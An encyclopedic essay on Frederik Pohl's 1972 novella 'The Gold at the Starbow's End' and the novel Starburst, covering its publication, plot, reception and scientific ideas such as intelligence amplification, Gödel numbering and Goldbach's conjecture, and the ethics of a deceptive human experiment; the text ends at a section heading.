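# Frederik Pohl's "The Gold at the Starbow's End" and Starburst: a story of amplified human intelligence

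## The 1972 novella: its origin, form and first reception

"The Gold at the Starbow's End" is a science fiction novella by the American writer Frederik Pohl (1919–2013). It appeared in the magazine *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact* in March 1972, and Pohl expanded it into the novel *Starburst* ten years later. In the story, the United States sends eight people on a voyage of about ten years to a planet of Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun. The scientist behind the mission made up the planet so that the crew would have nothing to do on the way but think, and they think so well that nobody on Earth can understand or control them.

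What happens to the crew can be described as intelligence amplification, which means making human minds more capable through training, drugs, tools or changes to the brain, rather than building machines that think. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of amplifying intelligence in 1956, so the idea was well over a decade old when Pohl used it in the novella. His astronauts' main aids are time, isolation and a library of hard problems.

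An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in intelligence, an idea from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good had computers in mind, but the reasoning also applies to any mind that can improve itself or other minds.

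### Pohl before 1972

Pohl was fifty-two when the novella came out and had done nearly every job in science fiction. As a teenager in New York he belonged to the Futurians, a club of science fiction fans, and *Amazing Stories* published one of his poems when he was seventeen. At twenty he was editing two magazines. After the war he became a literary agent, and in the 1950s he made his name with satire, above all *The Space Merchants* (1953), a novel he wrote with C. M. Kornbluth about an overcrowded, polluted world controlled by advertisers. Kingsley Amis praised the pair's work in *New Maps of Hell*, a survey of the genre that considerably raised Pohl's standing in Britain. From late 1961 to mid-1969 Pohl edited the magazines *Galaxy* and *If*, and *If* won three Hugos, the awards that members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on.

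John Clute and Brian Stableford, in SF Encyclopedia's *Pohl, Frederik*, find that the novels Pohl wrote alone in the 1950s and 1960s lack the vitality of those he wrote with Kornbluth, and they see a "sharp improvement" once he no longer edited full time. They name two 1972 stories, "The Gold at the Starbow's End" and "The Merchants of Venus", as important transitional works. The best-known books after that transition are *Man Plus* (1976), which won a Nebula, the award of the American science fiction writers' association, and *Gateway* (1977), which won a Nebula and a Hugo.

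"The Merchants of Venus" is easy to connect to Pohl's later books, because *Gateway* takes place in the same invented future. "The Gold at the Starbow's End" shares no setting with them, but it resembles *Man Plus* because both stories show people treating human beings as material for a large plan. In *Man Plus*, which Clute and Stableford call "effectively cynical", scientists rebuild a man's body so that he can live on Mars.

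In *The Ideas In Science Fiction*, a lecture from the 1970s, Pohl said that science fiction writers pick out a few trends in their own society and follow them to a disastrous end so that readers may avoid it; they do not predict. He compared the writer with a planner from the RAND Corporation, the American defence think tank, and imagined both listening to the Sermon on the Mount. The planner, he said, might with luck foresee St. Peter's basilica, but only the science fiction writer would foresee the Spanish Inquisition, or Thursday night bingo at the neighbourhood church. The novella could almost illustrate this, since its central figure on Earth is a planner who correctly foresees that his crew will make discoveries but very little of what comes with them.

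Later readers have guessed at more specific sources. James Wallace Harris, in Classics of Science Fiction's *The Gold at the Starbow's End by Frederik Pohl* (2023), saw Dr. Strangelove and Henry Kissinger in the planner, and wondered whether Pohl had drawn on Stanley Kubrick's films *Dr. Strangelove* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A 2023 reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations instead suggests the experiments that Americans carried out on people without their consent in the 1950s and 1960s, including tests of skin toxins and mind-altering drugs at Holmesburg prison, but does not know which of these Pohl had heard of. Both suggestions fit the story, but Pohl did not confirm either.

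### The plot

The story opens about a month into the flight, with a log entry by Lieutenant Colonel Sheffield N. Jackman, who commands the American starship *Constitution*. Jackman and his crew, four married couples in all, expect to explore and settle Alpha-Aleph, a planet of Alpha Centauri. They have little work to do, so they fill their days with the mathematical problems in the ship's library and with sex, for which the mission's planners have packed stimulants.

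In Washington, radical factions are fighting a guerrilla war outside the White House, and the prospect of a new planet is one of the few hopes the public has left. The president depends on Dr. Dieter von Knefhausen, a German-born scientist with a Nazi past who planned the mission. Then the Russians announce that there is no planet and that the Americans have sent eight people to their deaths. Under pressure from the president, Knefhausen admits the lie. He wanted a crew that would have nothing to do but think and would send its discoveries home.

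The crew do make discoveries, but they soon lose interest in anything Washington could use. They abandon Knefhausen's programme of study and their marriages. They cut off their little toes and use the bones to cast hexagrams, the six-line figures of the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination. They send a message encoded as an enormous number, which the best scientists on Earth cannot fully decode. They also find out what Knefhausen did to them. They now care more about art and philosophy than engineering, and through them they gain a command of the physical world that is almost godlike by the end. Meanwhile, society on Earth has gone from disorder to collapse, and the crew turn against the planet.

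### A story in two strands

Pohl tells the story in numbered sections headed alternately "Constitution" and "Washington". The "Constitution" sections are messages from the ship, at first in Jackman's voice and later in those of other crew members. The "Washington" sections are third-person narrative and stay close to Knefhausen. No narrator describes events aboard the ship from the outside.

The reader therefore knows the crew only through what they choose to send, as Knefhausen does. Both have to judge from a few pages of text whether the crew are brilliant, mad or making fun of Knefhausen, though the reader can also see his mistakes. The messages are also rare and slow to arrive. A signal takes a year from one light-year out and more than four years from Alpha Centauri, so the crew has always changed by the time Washington discusses what they sent. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations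 had the sense that generations of change were going by on the ship in a matter of months, and put that down to how little the communications let him see.

The arrangement also lets Pohl avoid an old difficulty with stories about superior minds, that an author cannot write out the reasoning of people far cleverer than himself. He can write what such people might bother to tell their inferiors: a result without its proof, a joke nobody at home gets, an apology for skipping the dull parts. Harris thought Pohl did this impressively. He placed the ship's half of the story in a line that includes Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* and Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, novels in which some human beings turn into something greater. The Washington half reminded him of Kornbluth's "The Marching Morons", a satire about a stupid future. Harris had no doubt that the Earth scenes were satirical,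 but could not decide whether Pohl was preaching the old dream of transcendence in the ship scenes or mocking it.

### Publication in *Analog*

The novella appeared in *Analog*, which had printed many of the best-known superman stories of the 1940s under its earlier name, *Astounding Science-Fiction*. John W. Campbell edited the magazine from 1937 until his death in July 1971, and Ben Bova, a writer of science fiction and popular science, took over that autumn. The March 1972 issue was one of the first with Bova's name on it. It cost sixty cents and had 180 pages, according to Author Wars' *Analog Science Fiction/Science Fact, March 1972*. John Schoenherr painted the cover, which featured Pohl's story. The issue also included Larry Niven's story "Cloak of Anarchy" and the first half of a factual article on Skylab, the space station that NASA was then preparing to launch, according to Menrva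 Books' list of its contents.

The novella could have been one of Campbell's last purchases or one of Bova's first. According to Black Gate's *Analog, February 1972* (2016), the magazine bought no stories between Campbell's death and Bova's arrival in November 1971. The reviewer concludes that Campbell had probably chosen everything in the February issue. The novella appeared in the March issue, which falls right at the changeover between the two editors' purchases.

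The question is of some interest because some readers reportedly objected to the story. One reader, commenting decades later at Science Fiction Ruminations, recalled that it had "absolutely freaked out" some of Campbell's old following. He could not remember whether the satire or the fairly mild sex was the cause, and he wondered whether Campbell himself had bought the story. The reviewer, drawing on Mike Ashley's history of the science fiction magazines, replied that readers had blamed Bova for several things that Campbell had in fact accepted, including some "scandalous" artwork. These recollections make it likely that some subscribers objected, but they don't show how many.

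A better-documented complaint concerned the science. In *StarBow*, a 2002 note, the blogger who signs himself ^z recalls writing to the editor as a teenager about two errors. One was in the title. "Starbow" is a crew member's word for the band of colour that the stars form when a ship travels close to the speed of light. Motion shifts light from stars ahead towards blue and from those behind towards red, and Pohl pictured the colours between as a rainbow-like ring around the sky, halfway between the ship's bow and stern.

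He had left out aberration, the effect that makes rain seem to slant towards a moving car. For a star at right angles to the ship's path, the cosine of the angle at which the crew see it, measured from straight ahead, equals the ship's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At nine-tenths of light speed that angle is about 26 degrees. The stars appear to crowd towards the bow, so any coloured ring would be a small circle in front of the ship. ^z adds that even this ring would probably be too muddy to make out, because the shift that colours it also brings infrared and ultraviolet light into the visible range. Schoenherr also put the ring in the wrong place on his cover.

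The other error was in the crew's coded message. Pohl used Gödel numbering, a way of turning any text into a single whole number from which the text can be recovered, and he printed the number. It has thousands of digits and supposedly holds an encyclopaedia of new science. ^z pointed out that a Gödel number of that size can hold only a few words. Thirty years on, ^z still remembered the story as well written, and regarded looking for such errors as part of the game between science fiction writers and their readers.

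### Awards, reviews and reprints

The novella was a finalist for the field's two main prizes, the Hugo and the Nebula, but won neither. The 1973 Hugo for best novella went to Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Word for World Is Forest", and the Nebula went to Arthur C. Clarke's "A Meeting with Medusa". Pohl's novella came first in its category in that year's readers' poll by *Locus*, the field's newsletter. Pohl did win a Hugo in 1973 for a short story, "The Meeting", which he had completed from material left by Kornbluth, who died in 1958.

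Pohl's story faced strong competition for the Hugo, including Gene Wolfe's "The Fifth Head of Cerberus". When readers argued over the result at Science Fiction Ruminations in 2023, one put Wolfe first by a wide margin and Pohl's two 1972 novellas roughly level in second place. Another would have chosen Le Guin over Pohl. Nobody in the discussion thought Pohl's story was out of place on the ballot.

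Ballantine reprinted the story within months, as the title story of a collection of Pohl's recent work in August 1972, and David Hartwell, then a young critic and later one of the most influential editors in the field, reviewed the collection in *Locus* on 25 August, as Author Wars' *The Gold at the Starbow's End* records. Gollancz published a British edition in 1973, and Panther published another in 1975.

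Two annual anthologies also included the novella. Donald Wollheim chose it for *The 1973 Annual World's Best SF*, and Pohl chose it for *Best Science Fiction for 1972*, which he edited and Ace published. A reader at Science Fiction Ruminations recalled Pohl's excuse for including his own work, which was that he had overspent the budget and was the only author he was willing to ask to take less money. Pohl apparently added that the story belonged in a best-of-the-year volume anyway. Wollheim's choice and the *Locus* vote suggest that many others agreed.

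Hartwell included the story in *The World Treasury of Science Fiction* in 1989. Harris describes that book as the last major anthology to include it, and blames the story's length for how seldom others have used it. Since 2005 the story has been available in *Platinum Pohl*, a collection of thirty of Pohl's stories.

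## How the crew become more intelligent than anyone on Earth

The crew's rise begins with boredom. In the Day 40 message, in the text of the 1982 novel that Baen publishes online, Jackman reports that the ship runs itself and that the crew finished their checks weeks ago. Knefhausen had foreseen this and supplied worksheets, which begin with number theory and the logic of statements. The crew ignore them at first. Two of them play a lot of chess, and another starts turning *War and Peace* into verse. They change their minds over dinner one night, when Jim Barstow repeats Knefhausen's argument that mathematics is a good pastime because it has occupied great minds for thousands of years, it adds no weight to the ship, and nobody has to lose.

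By Day 40 a crew member named Letski has spent ten days looking for a formula for prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. W. H. Mills published one such formula in 1947, but it contains a constant that nobody can work out without already knowing the primes. Jackman's wife Flo has picked a harder problem, Goldbach's conjecture. Jackman says that two months earlier she "couldn't add up a laundry list".

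### Goldbach's conjecture

Christian Goldbach proposed the conjecture to Leonhard Euler in a letter of 1742. In its modern form, the conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 5 and 23. Flo attacks it with the theory of congruences, the arithmetic of remainders. Congruences are very good at showing that an equation has no solution, but a proof of Goldbach's conjecture must show that a solution exists for every even number greater than 2. A proof by congruences alone would therefore surprise mathematicians far more than the truth of the conjecture, which most of them already believe.

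The conjecture is still open. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treated it as unproved on 4 December 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes spread out, with the AI model Claude in November.

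In September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. This version states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Such numbers include every prime, which has one factor, as well as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). Alexander Mangerel had proved it in 2024 for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof covers every even number above 2 and doesn't need that assumption.

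In the novel, one of the crew proves Goldbach's conjecture in full. Of all the crew's achievements, this would be the easiest for Earth to use, because people can check a proof that they could never have found. They also have to check that it proves what the sender announced. Karazoupis wrote an incorrect version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using a kind of subtraction that stops at zero. The single pair 3 + 3 then counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the statement he gave them was true, although it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

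### A denser language

In the novel, the crew invent a language within a year. It packs more meaning into each phrase than English does, and they soon find English clumsy and slow, though one of the eight never masters the new language. Their work in mathematics leads naturally to the invention, since anyone who spends months on hard problems learns the value of good notation. Long multiplication, for example, is easy in Arabic numerals and laborious in Roman ones. Pohl's readers also knew the idea of such a language from Robert Heinlein's "Gulf" (1949), in which a secret society of supermen thinks in a compressed language named Speedtalk.

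Gwern Branwen argues in *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* that such a language would not make its speakers better thinkers in general. Lojban has a grammar built on formal logic, E-Prime is English without the verb "to be", and General Semantics was a movement for improving thought by reforming language, yet none of them has made its users noticeably more rational or intelligent. Specialised notations do work, and Branwen explains that this is because they store discoveries about one subject. James Clerk Maxwell first published his theory of electromagnetism as twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside and others took years to reduce them to the four that students now learn. Those four make physics easier because somebody had already found out which operations come up all the time and deserve short symbols, but a language for every subject cannot give short symbols to everything.

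The objection is strong against a language that makes people cleverer by its grammar alone. It is weaker against the crew's language if they build it as they go, coining words for things they have already discovered. Such a language could speed up their mathematics a good deal, though it would be as much a record of their progress as a cause of it. It would not explain why people who are good at number theory should also become deep in art and philosophy, as the crew do.

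Ramsey sentences, which appear in three of the ship's messages in the novella, are another way to do without ordinary vocabulary. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930 at twenty-six, asked what a scientific theory still asserts once we stop taking its technical terms for granted. For example, the theory "Electrons enter the wire when the switch closes, and electrons make the wire warm" has the Ramsey sentence "There is something that enters the wire when the switch closes and makes the wire warm." In symbols, a theory T(t, o), with theoretical terms t and observational terms o, becomes ∃x T(x, o). The Ramsey sentence drops the word "electron" but still implies every prediction the theory makes about switches and warm wires.

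A Ramsey sentence would let the crew reason about things that nobody has named yet. It can't give them new facts, since it has the same observable consequences as the theory it replaces. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a worse problem in a similar proposal by Bertrand Russell. If the world contains enough objects, some arrangement of them will nearly always fit the description, so the sentence may be only trivially true.

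### The message as a single number

When the crew want to send home a large body of new knowledge, they find English too slow. By then they know prime numbers very well, and they use Gödel numbering instead, a method Kurt Gödel devised in 1931 for the proofs of his incompleteness theorems. As Scientific American explains, Gödel needed to make statements about a mathematical system while working inside it, and he did so by assigning each statement a number.

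The scheme in the novel gives A the value 1, B the value 2 and so on, and Re: Factor's *Gödel Numbering* (2015) describes the same one. The value of each letter becomes the exponent, or power, of the next prime. The word BAD has the values 2, 1 and 4, and the first three primes are 2, 3 and 5, so its number is

2² × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 4 × 3 × 625 = 7,500.

To recover the word, the receiver divides the number by 2 as many times as possible (twice), then by 3 (once), then by 5 (four times), and reads off 2, 1, 4. Only one word is possible, because a whole number breaks down into primes in only one way.

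The code is fragile. If one wrong digit turns 7,500 into 7,501, the factors become 13 and 577, and with a blank counting as 0, the receiver gets two As with ninety-nine blanks between them. The code is also very wasteful. In *Goedel (#147)*, a puzzle for programmers, Hugh Sasse encoded the word "Ruby" and a line break, giving each character its standard computer value plus one. Those five characters produced a 266-digit number.

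Pohl's crew get round the size by sending a short sum that produces the enormous number. Sasse copied it from the novel as

3.875 × 12²⁶ + 1973⁸⁵⁴ + 331⁸⁵² + 17²⁰⁰⁸ + 3⁹⁷⁰⁷ + 2⁸⁸ − 78.

In this form the total has 4,632 digits, enough for about thirty words of English in the crew's code. ^z, who had objected to the size of the magazine's number, recalls that Pohl corrected it for the novel as much as he could. Sasse's copy may have lost a level of exponents, in which case the real total is vastly larger.

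The crew's message is also supposed to baffle the best scientists on Earth, but ^z also objected that remainders make its beginning easy to read. The first letter depends only on how many times 2 divides the number. Powers of 3, when divided by 16, leave remainders of 3, 9, 11 and 1 in a repeating cycle, so 3⁹⁷⁰⁷ leaves 11. The powers of 1973, 331 and 17 leave 9, 1 and 1, and the terms with 12²⁶ and 2⁸⁸ leave 0. Since 9 + 1 + 1 + 11 − 78 = −56, which is divisible by 8 but not by 16, 2 divides the number exactly three times, and the first letter is C. The same method shows that 3, 5 and 7 do not divide the number, so the message as Sasse copied it starts with a C and three blanks.

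### Why a short sum cannot hold an encyclopaedia

Pohl may have had in mind J. W. Swanson's story "Godel Numbers", which uses the same trick and which he published as editor of Galaxy in 1969. In the story, three American academics study a black stone from Egypt marked with nine rows of slanted lines. They read the rows as a sum of three huge numbers, and a computer factors the total to produce a map of an island and a dictionary of an unknown language.

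We can see why neither message could work by counting the possibilities. Suppose each of the nine rows on Swanson's stone can have up to fifty lines and can be indented or not. Each row then has a hundred possibilities, and the whole stone has 100⁹, or 10¹⁸. A string of a dozen or so letters has about as many, so the stone can hold only about as much information as that string.

The crew have more room, but not nearly enough. If they use twenty symbols (the ten digits, the signs for arithmetic, brackets and a few more), they can write about 10¹³⁰ expressions of up to a hundred symbols. An alphabet of twenty-six letters and a space gives about 10¹⁴³¹ texts of a thousand characters, which is less than a page. Each expression can stand for at most one text, so fewer than one text in 10¹³⁰⁰ has an expression that short. A cleverer code doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how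 the code works.

A defender of the story can reply that the crew choose what they send, so they need only one message for which the trick works. Such messages exist; for example, the Gödel number of a thousand As in a row is the product of the first thousand primes, which anyone can write in a line. The crew could also reword the same content until one version happened to match a short sum. But they would need something like 10¹³⁰¹ wordings before they could expect a match, and two choices for each of two hundred words would give them only about 10⁶⁰.

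Even a lucky match would carry little information. A receiver who gets one of 10¹³⁰ possible expressions learns only which one the crew picked, and about ninety letters could carry the same amount of information. Swanson's characters mention the one exception: if you have memorised the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a volume and page number can bring a great deal of information to mind. That works because you already had the information, but the crew are trying to send science that nobody on Earth has.

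### Hexagrams, bodies and matter

In the novel, the crew's interest in numbers leads them to random numbers, and from there to divination with the I Ching. Each of its hexagrams has six lines, either broken or unbroken, which gives 2⁶, or 64, possibilities. The crew use bones from their own toes for the divination, and losing the toes bothers them little because they have learned to ignore pain and to grow the toes back. They combine the hexagrams with an analysis of Knefhausen's personality to work out that he lied to them.

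A random hexagram holds six bits of information (six yes-or-no answers), slightly more than one letter of the alphabet, and none of it concerns Alpha Centauri or Knefhausen. *On the Existence of Powerful Natural Languages* makes the same objection to people who look for knowledge in Sanskrit or in the numerical values of Biblical words, which is that nobody put the information there. More charitably, a random figure with an obscure text attached can push a group of clever people off their usual line of thought, and the insight could then come from their own analysis of Knefhausen.

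After learning to control their own bodies, the crew learn to control matter in general. In the novel, they start using asteroids and comets to make the planet that Knefhausen promised them. The earlier steps follow from one another well enough. Practice at mathematics gives the crew a feeling for notation, they develop notation into a language, and they use primes for the code. It is much harder to see how any of this teaches a person to regrow a toe, and Pohl describes the results but leaves out most of the method.

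### Physics without a laboratory

Mathematicians can get by without experiments, so the crew's proofs are easy to believe. Physicists usually need them, as two papers from the years just after the novella show. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa tried to explain a small asymmetry that experimenters had seen in the decay of particles called kaons by proposing that there could be six kinds of quark, when experiments supported only three. Experimenters found the sixth in 1995. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published an elegant theory that united three of the four known forces and implied that protons decay. In the 1980s experimenters watched huge tanks of water for decaying protons, saw none, and ruled out the simplest form of the theory. Excellent physicists produced both ideas with little more than pencil and paper, and it took experiments to show which was right.

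The crew do have some data, from the ship's library and from the astronomical observations Jackman mentions. A much better mind would presumably learn more from old results than their discoverers did, and physics in 1972 had many unexplained results. Once the crew can manipulate matter directly, they also have a better laboratory than anyone on Earth, but they would seem to need the new physics before they could do that.

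The starbow is a small example of how reasoning can go wrong. Pohl reasoned from the colour shift but left out aberration. In 1979, John McKinley and Paul Doherty calculated the view from a fast ship and found no starbow.

### Good's loop and Vinge's amplification

In Good's 1965 argument, each improved machine designs the next one. Whether that leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how the gains change from round to round. If every round makes the designer 10 per cent better, its ability doubles about every seven rounds. If the first round adds 10 per cent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent.

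The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good and then described a second route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it might well be easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. In his account, the improvement is mostly in the connection between people and computers. His examples include teams of humans and chess programs, networks that make a group more capable than its members, and direct links to the brain. Better tools help people build still better tools. The pace depends largely on computer hardware, and Vinge estimated from its steady progress that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

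The ship's computer plays little part in making Pohl's crew more intelligent. They improve their own training, notation and language, and each improvement helps with the others. They don't have to wait for anything to be manufactured between rounds of improvement, so their pace depends on how many hours they can think and how fast eight people can teach one another. They might therefore progress quickly at first, but their gains would probably shrink, as most students' do, because the same eight brains do the work in every round. Control of their own bodies could change this. People who can regrow a toe might also be able to rebuild their brains, and each improved brain would then be better at making the next improvement, as in Good's argument.

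Vinge also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and he doubted that speed could produce it, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog life might never arrive at a single human insight. Knefhausen's plan supplies only time and quiet, which belong with the weak kind. Eight people with ten free years have eighty years of thinking between them, and forty mathematicians at a university have the same amount in two years. The mathematicians also have to teach and sit on committees, so the crew would do better than those figures suggest. They might well come home with some remarkable theorems, but they would need to change their brains to become as different from us as Pohl makes them.

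## The faked mission, its justification and its failure

Knefhausen wanted his crew to make discoveries and did not intend to make them so different from everyone else. Most of his argument for how to get those discoveries is sensible. According to mporcius, a blogger who reviews old science fiction, Knefhausen tells the president in the novel that the free world needs scientific breakthroughs to outlast the communist East, and that eight brilliant people with no distractions will probably produce some.

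Some historical cases support this. Isaac Newton did much of his early work on calculus and gravity at his family's farm, after plague closed Cambridge in 1665. In 1940 the French mathematician André Weil worked out one of the most important results of his career in a military prison, where he was held for failing to report for duty. He joked to his wife that he might need to spend a few months of every year locked up. Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they leave out the people who were isolated and discovered nothing. But Knefhausen chooses his crew of eight carefully, and they have nineteen earned degrees between them.

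The secrecy is the weak point in Knefhausen's justification, though he has reasons for it too. A crew who knew they had nowhere to land would probably spend the voyage trying to save themselves, and might never work on number theory. The lie also helps get the ship funded. Voters with no jobs would hardly buy a starship so that eight people could think in peace, but they are proud of a new planet. Knefhausen can weigh a whole country against eight lives, and governments send far more people than that to die in wars. But the crew, unlike soldiers, don't know the danger they are being sent into.

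### The lie on Earth

The lie works at first because so few people can check it. When Pohl wrote the novella, astronomers had not confirmed any planet around another star, and they did not find one in the Alpha Centauri system until 2016. In the novel, the supposed discoverer is Dr. Hauptmann, an astronomer at the American radio telescope on the far side of the Moon. Soviet astronomers, who also have a telescope there, announce that Alpha Centauri has no planet more than 500 kilometres wide, about a seventh of the Moon's width, and nothing the crew could land on. Observatories in Paris, Trieste and England confirm their calculations.

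Knefhausen tells the Cabinet that the calculations are fine but the Soviet telescope is too crude, and that the American one collects a hundred times as much information. He then shows two photographs that an American space probe supposedly took about four months apart. As the projector switches quickly between them, one dot jumps from side to side while the others stay still. The Cabinet is delighted. The method is sound, since Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930 by comparing photographs this way, but the foreign observatories have checked only the Soviet figures. The photographs come from Knefhausen's own side, and nobody in the room asks an outsider to examine the original tapes.

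His success does not last. He has to take the subway to his next meeting with the president, and marines strip-search him before letting him in. He ends up admitting the deception and defending it with the argument about breakthroughs. According to the 1982 Kirkus review *Starburst by Frederik Pohl*, the public later learns of the swindle too, and that ruins him.

The president's innocence is less clear. In mporcius's summary, Knefhausen has tricked him into lying to the world. But on launch day the president's chief aide already senses that a secret is being kept from the aide himself, which suggests that the president may have known at least part of it.

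### The lie on the ship

On Day 40 the crew suspect nothing. In the Baen Books text, Jackman thanks Knefhausen as the crew's "godfather" and looks forward to seeing Earth again in twenty years or so.

By Day 130 the crew still haven't seen Alpha-Aleph, even with a disc in the telescope to block the star's light. Jackman finds this funny rather than alarming, and expects the blueshift of starlight to hide the planet until the ship slows down. Jim Barstow is less easily satisfied. He has been dropping hints, and he and Letski have nearly come to blows over something they won't explain until they are sure of it. The crew eventually work out the truth from their hexagrams and their analysis of Knefhausen's personality, although their failure to see the planet was a much better clue.

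While deceiving the crew, Knefhausen told them that they were part of a great experiment and must always tell the truth. Jackman repeats this in the Day 130 message, also at Baen Books, and adds that the crew tell "just about everything".

The crew had already begun to leave things out of their reports. The novel, unlike the novella, has scenes on board, and in one of them Jackman is dictating his report on Day 95 when the ship lurches. Letski and Will Becklund are back by the engine, and when Jackman calls them they laugh and say it is a maintenance check. Becklund's wife, Ann, advises Jackman not to shock the old German, so he doesn't mention the lurch and ends with thanks for the "pleasure cruise". Knefhausen chuckles over the report while he waits to see the president, and takes it as proof that everything is going to plan.

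In his Day 130 message, Jackman mentions minor damage to the ship, remarks that Will Becklund had no business being there, and reports that everyone is healthy. Becklund dies early in the novel, and this looks very much like the accident that killed him. Jackman doesn't need superhuman intelligence to deceive mission control in this way, because he is the only person who writes home.

### Discoveries that do Washington no good

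The mission succeeds as an experiment within months. By Day 130 Barstow has proved Goldbach's conjecture and, according to Jackman, solved most of the other classic problems of mathematics. Eve Barstow has filled two people's teeth using acupuncture instead of an anaesthetic. As Knefhausen predicted, the bored, gifted crew turn to hard problems and solve them.

For the plan to work as policy, the crew must also choose to send home what they find, people on Earth must understand it, and somebody in Washington must still be able to use it. All three conditions fail. Transmitting takes more power the farther the ship travels, and the crew want the power for their own research. When they decide to send a sample of their work, they vote for a verse retelling of *War and Peace* over Barstow's proofs. They still care about engineering when it is useful to them, but they have no wish to do it for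 Washington. As Steven Silver notes in *Starburst*, his review of the novel, they redesign the ship and breed vegetables that grow as French fries or poached eggs.

The best scientists on Earth cannot understand the crew's later messages, including one written as an enormous number. By then the government is losing control of the country and could hardly have built anything new, even from clear instructions. The crew also learn what Knefhausen did and become his enemies. In the novel, one of them directs a beam of particles at Earth.

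### Would honesty have helped?

The lie explains only part of what goes wrong between the crew and Earth. The crew's aims change as they grow more intelligent, people on Earth can no longer understand or check what they are doing, and Knefhausen has wronged the crew.

The crew's aims change early. By Day 130 they have already dropped number theory because they had "worked out all the fun parts". They don't yet know that they have been sent to their deaths, so they can't be doing this for revenge. Knefhausen's secrecy does make it easier for them to stop, though. He gave them mathematics as a pastime, which they were free to drop when it bored them, and nobody had asked them to solve anything for their country. If Knefhausen had told them what he wanted and why, they might have felt some duty to continue, at least for a while. He never asked them for a promise, though even a promise might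 not have kept them working for long once they lost interest.

People on Earth would also find it hard to tell from the letters whether the crew had lost interest in engineering or were hiding their engineering work because of a grudge. The French mathematician Jean Leray, an expert on fluid motion, spent most of the Second World War in a German prison camp. He feared that the Germans would make him work for their war effort, so he presented himself as a topologist, a specialist in the abstract study of shape. The ideas he developed in the camp became central to modern mathematics but were of no use to his captors.

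Honesty would have helped with some of the failures of understanding. According to Kirkus Reviews, the crew torment mission control with cryptic messages in obscure Chinese dialects once they know about the swindle. A crew with no grievance would have had no reason to do that. Such a crew might even have written textbooks, and Eve Barstow, who never masters the new language, could have warned the others when an explanation was too hard for Earth. But on Day 130, when he bears Knefhausen no ill will, Jackman already finds it tiring to talk "the way you people talk to each other". Even with a friendly crew, people on Earth could check a proof or test a machine but would have to take advice about politics or philosophy largely on trust.

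Knefhausen could have avoided wronging the volunteers by telling them the truth, provided that they had a way home, but this might not have made them kind. In the novel, most of them come to treat their own children, who have never lied to anyone, as labour for building their planet. mporcius reads the book as a study of how power corrupts, since its most intelligent and powerful characters are also the least decent. Eve, whom Knefhausen deceived like the rest, stays humane, but she is also one of those who change least. If Knefhausen had been honest, the crew would probably have become geniuses who ignored Earth rather than attacked it. He might also have had no mission, because the promise of a planet persuaded the country to pay for it.

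### Experiments without consent

The crew consented to a dangerous voyage, but Knefhausen let them make sacrifices for a planet he had invented. In the novel, Jim and Eve Barstow have talked about giving up any real chance of raising a family. They agreed that it would hurt but mattered less than the chance to be among the first people to visit a planet of another star.

American judges set out rules for experiments on people in 1947, when they tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. Under the Nuremberg Code, subjects must know what an experiment involves, agree to it freely and be able to stop. Experimenters must not run an experiment they expect to kill the subjects, except perhaps when they are subjects themselves. Knefhausen breaks all of these rules, and the exception does not apply to him because he stays in Washington.

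Joachim Boaz, the reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations, reads the novella as a satire of the military-industrial complex after the Second World War, which would sacrifice citizens for national security at taxpayers' expense. Besides the Holmesburg prison tests, he cites Operation Top Hat, a 1953 exercise in which the US Army exposed its own personnel to chemical weapons. The best-known American case became public in July 1972, four months after the novella appeared, so Pohl could not have drawn on it. The Associated Press reported that the US Public Health Service had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for forty years while telling them that they were receiving treatment. People who bought Pohl's collection that August could have read the story with this case in mind.

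Boaz's reading fits the setting well, but the plot complicates it. Knefhausen has to deceive the Cabinet as well as the crew, so the government is guilty mainly of wishful thinking, not of knowingly deciding to sacrifice anyone.

Silver points instead to Knefhausen's membership in the Hitler Youth. Although Knefhausen calls the astronauts his "children", Silver thinks he regards them as fit only for experimentation, as the Nazis regarded concentration camp prisoners. Pohl gives some grounds for this. At a White House party, Knefhausen remembers without shame how his unit drove a thousand Russian prisoners of war through frozen fields to gather the last turnips and potatoes. He also has an obvious real counterpart in Wernher von Braun, who used slave labour from the camps to build rockets for Hitler and later built rockets for NASA.

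But Knefhausen never believed in Nazi doctrine. He joined to get ahead, and he is proud of his astronauts. The resemblance lies in his willingness to treat people as expendable, though he doesn't hate them. In a passage that mporcius quotes from the novel, someone tells a scientist, evidently Knefhausen, that he is behaving like "a tinpot Jehovah" and using human beings like laboratory rats.

### Sturgeon and Disch

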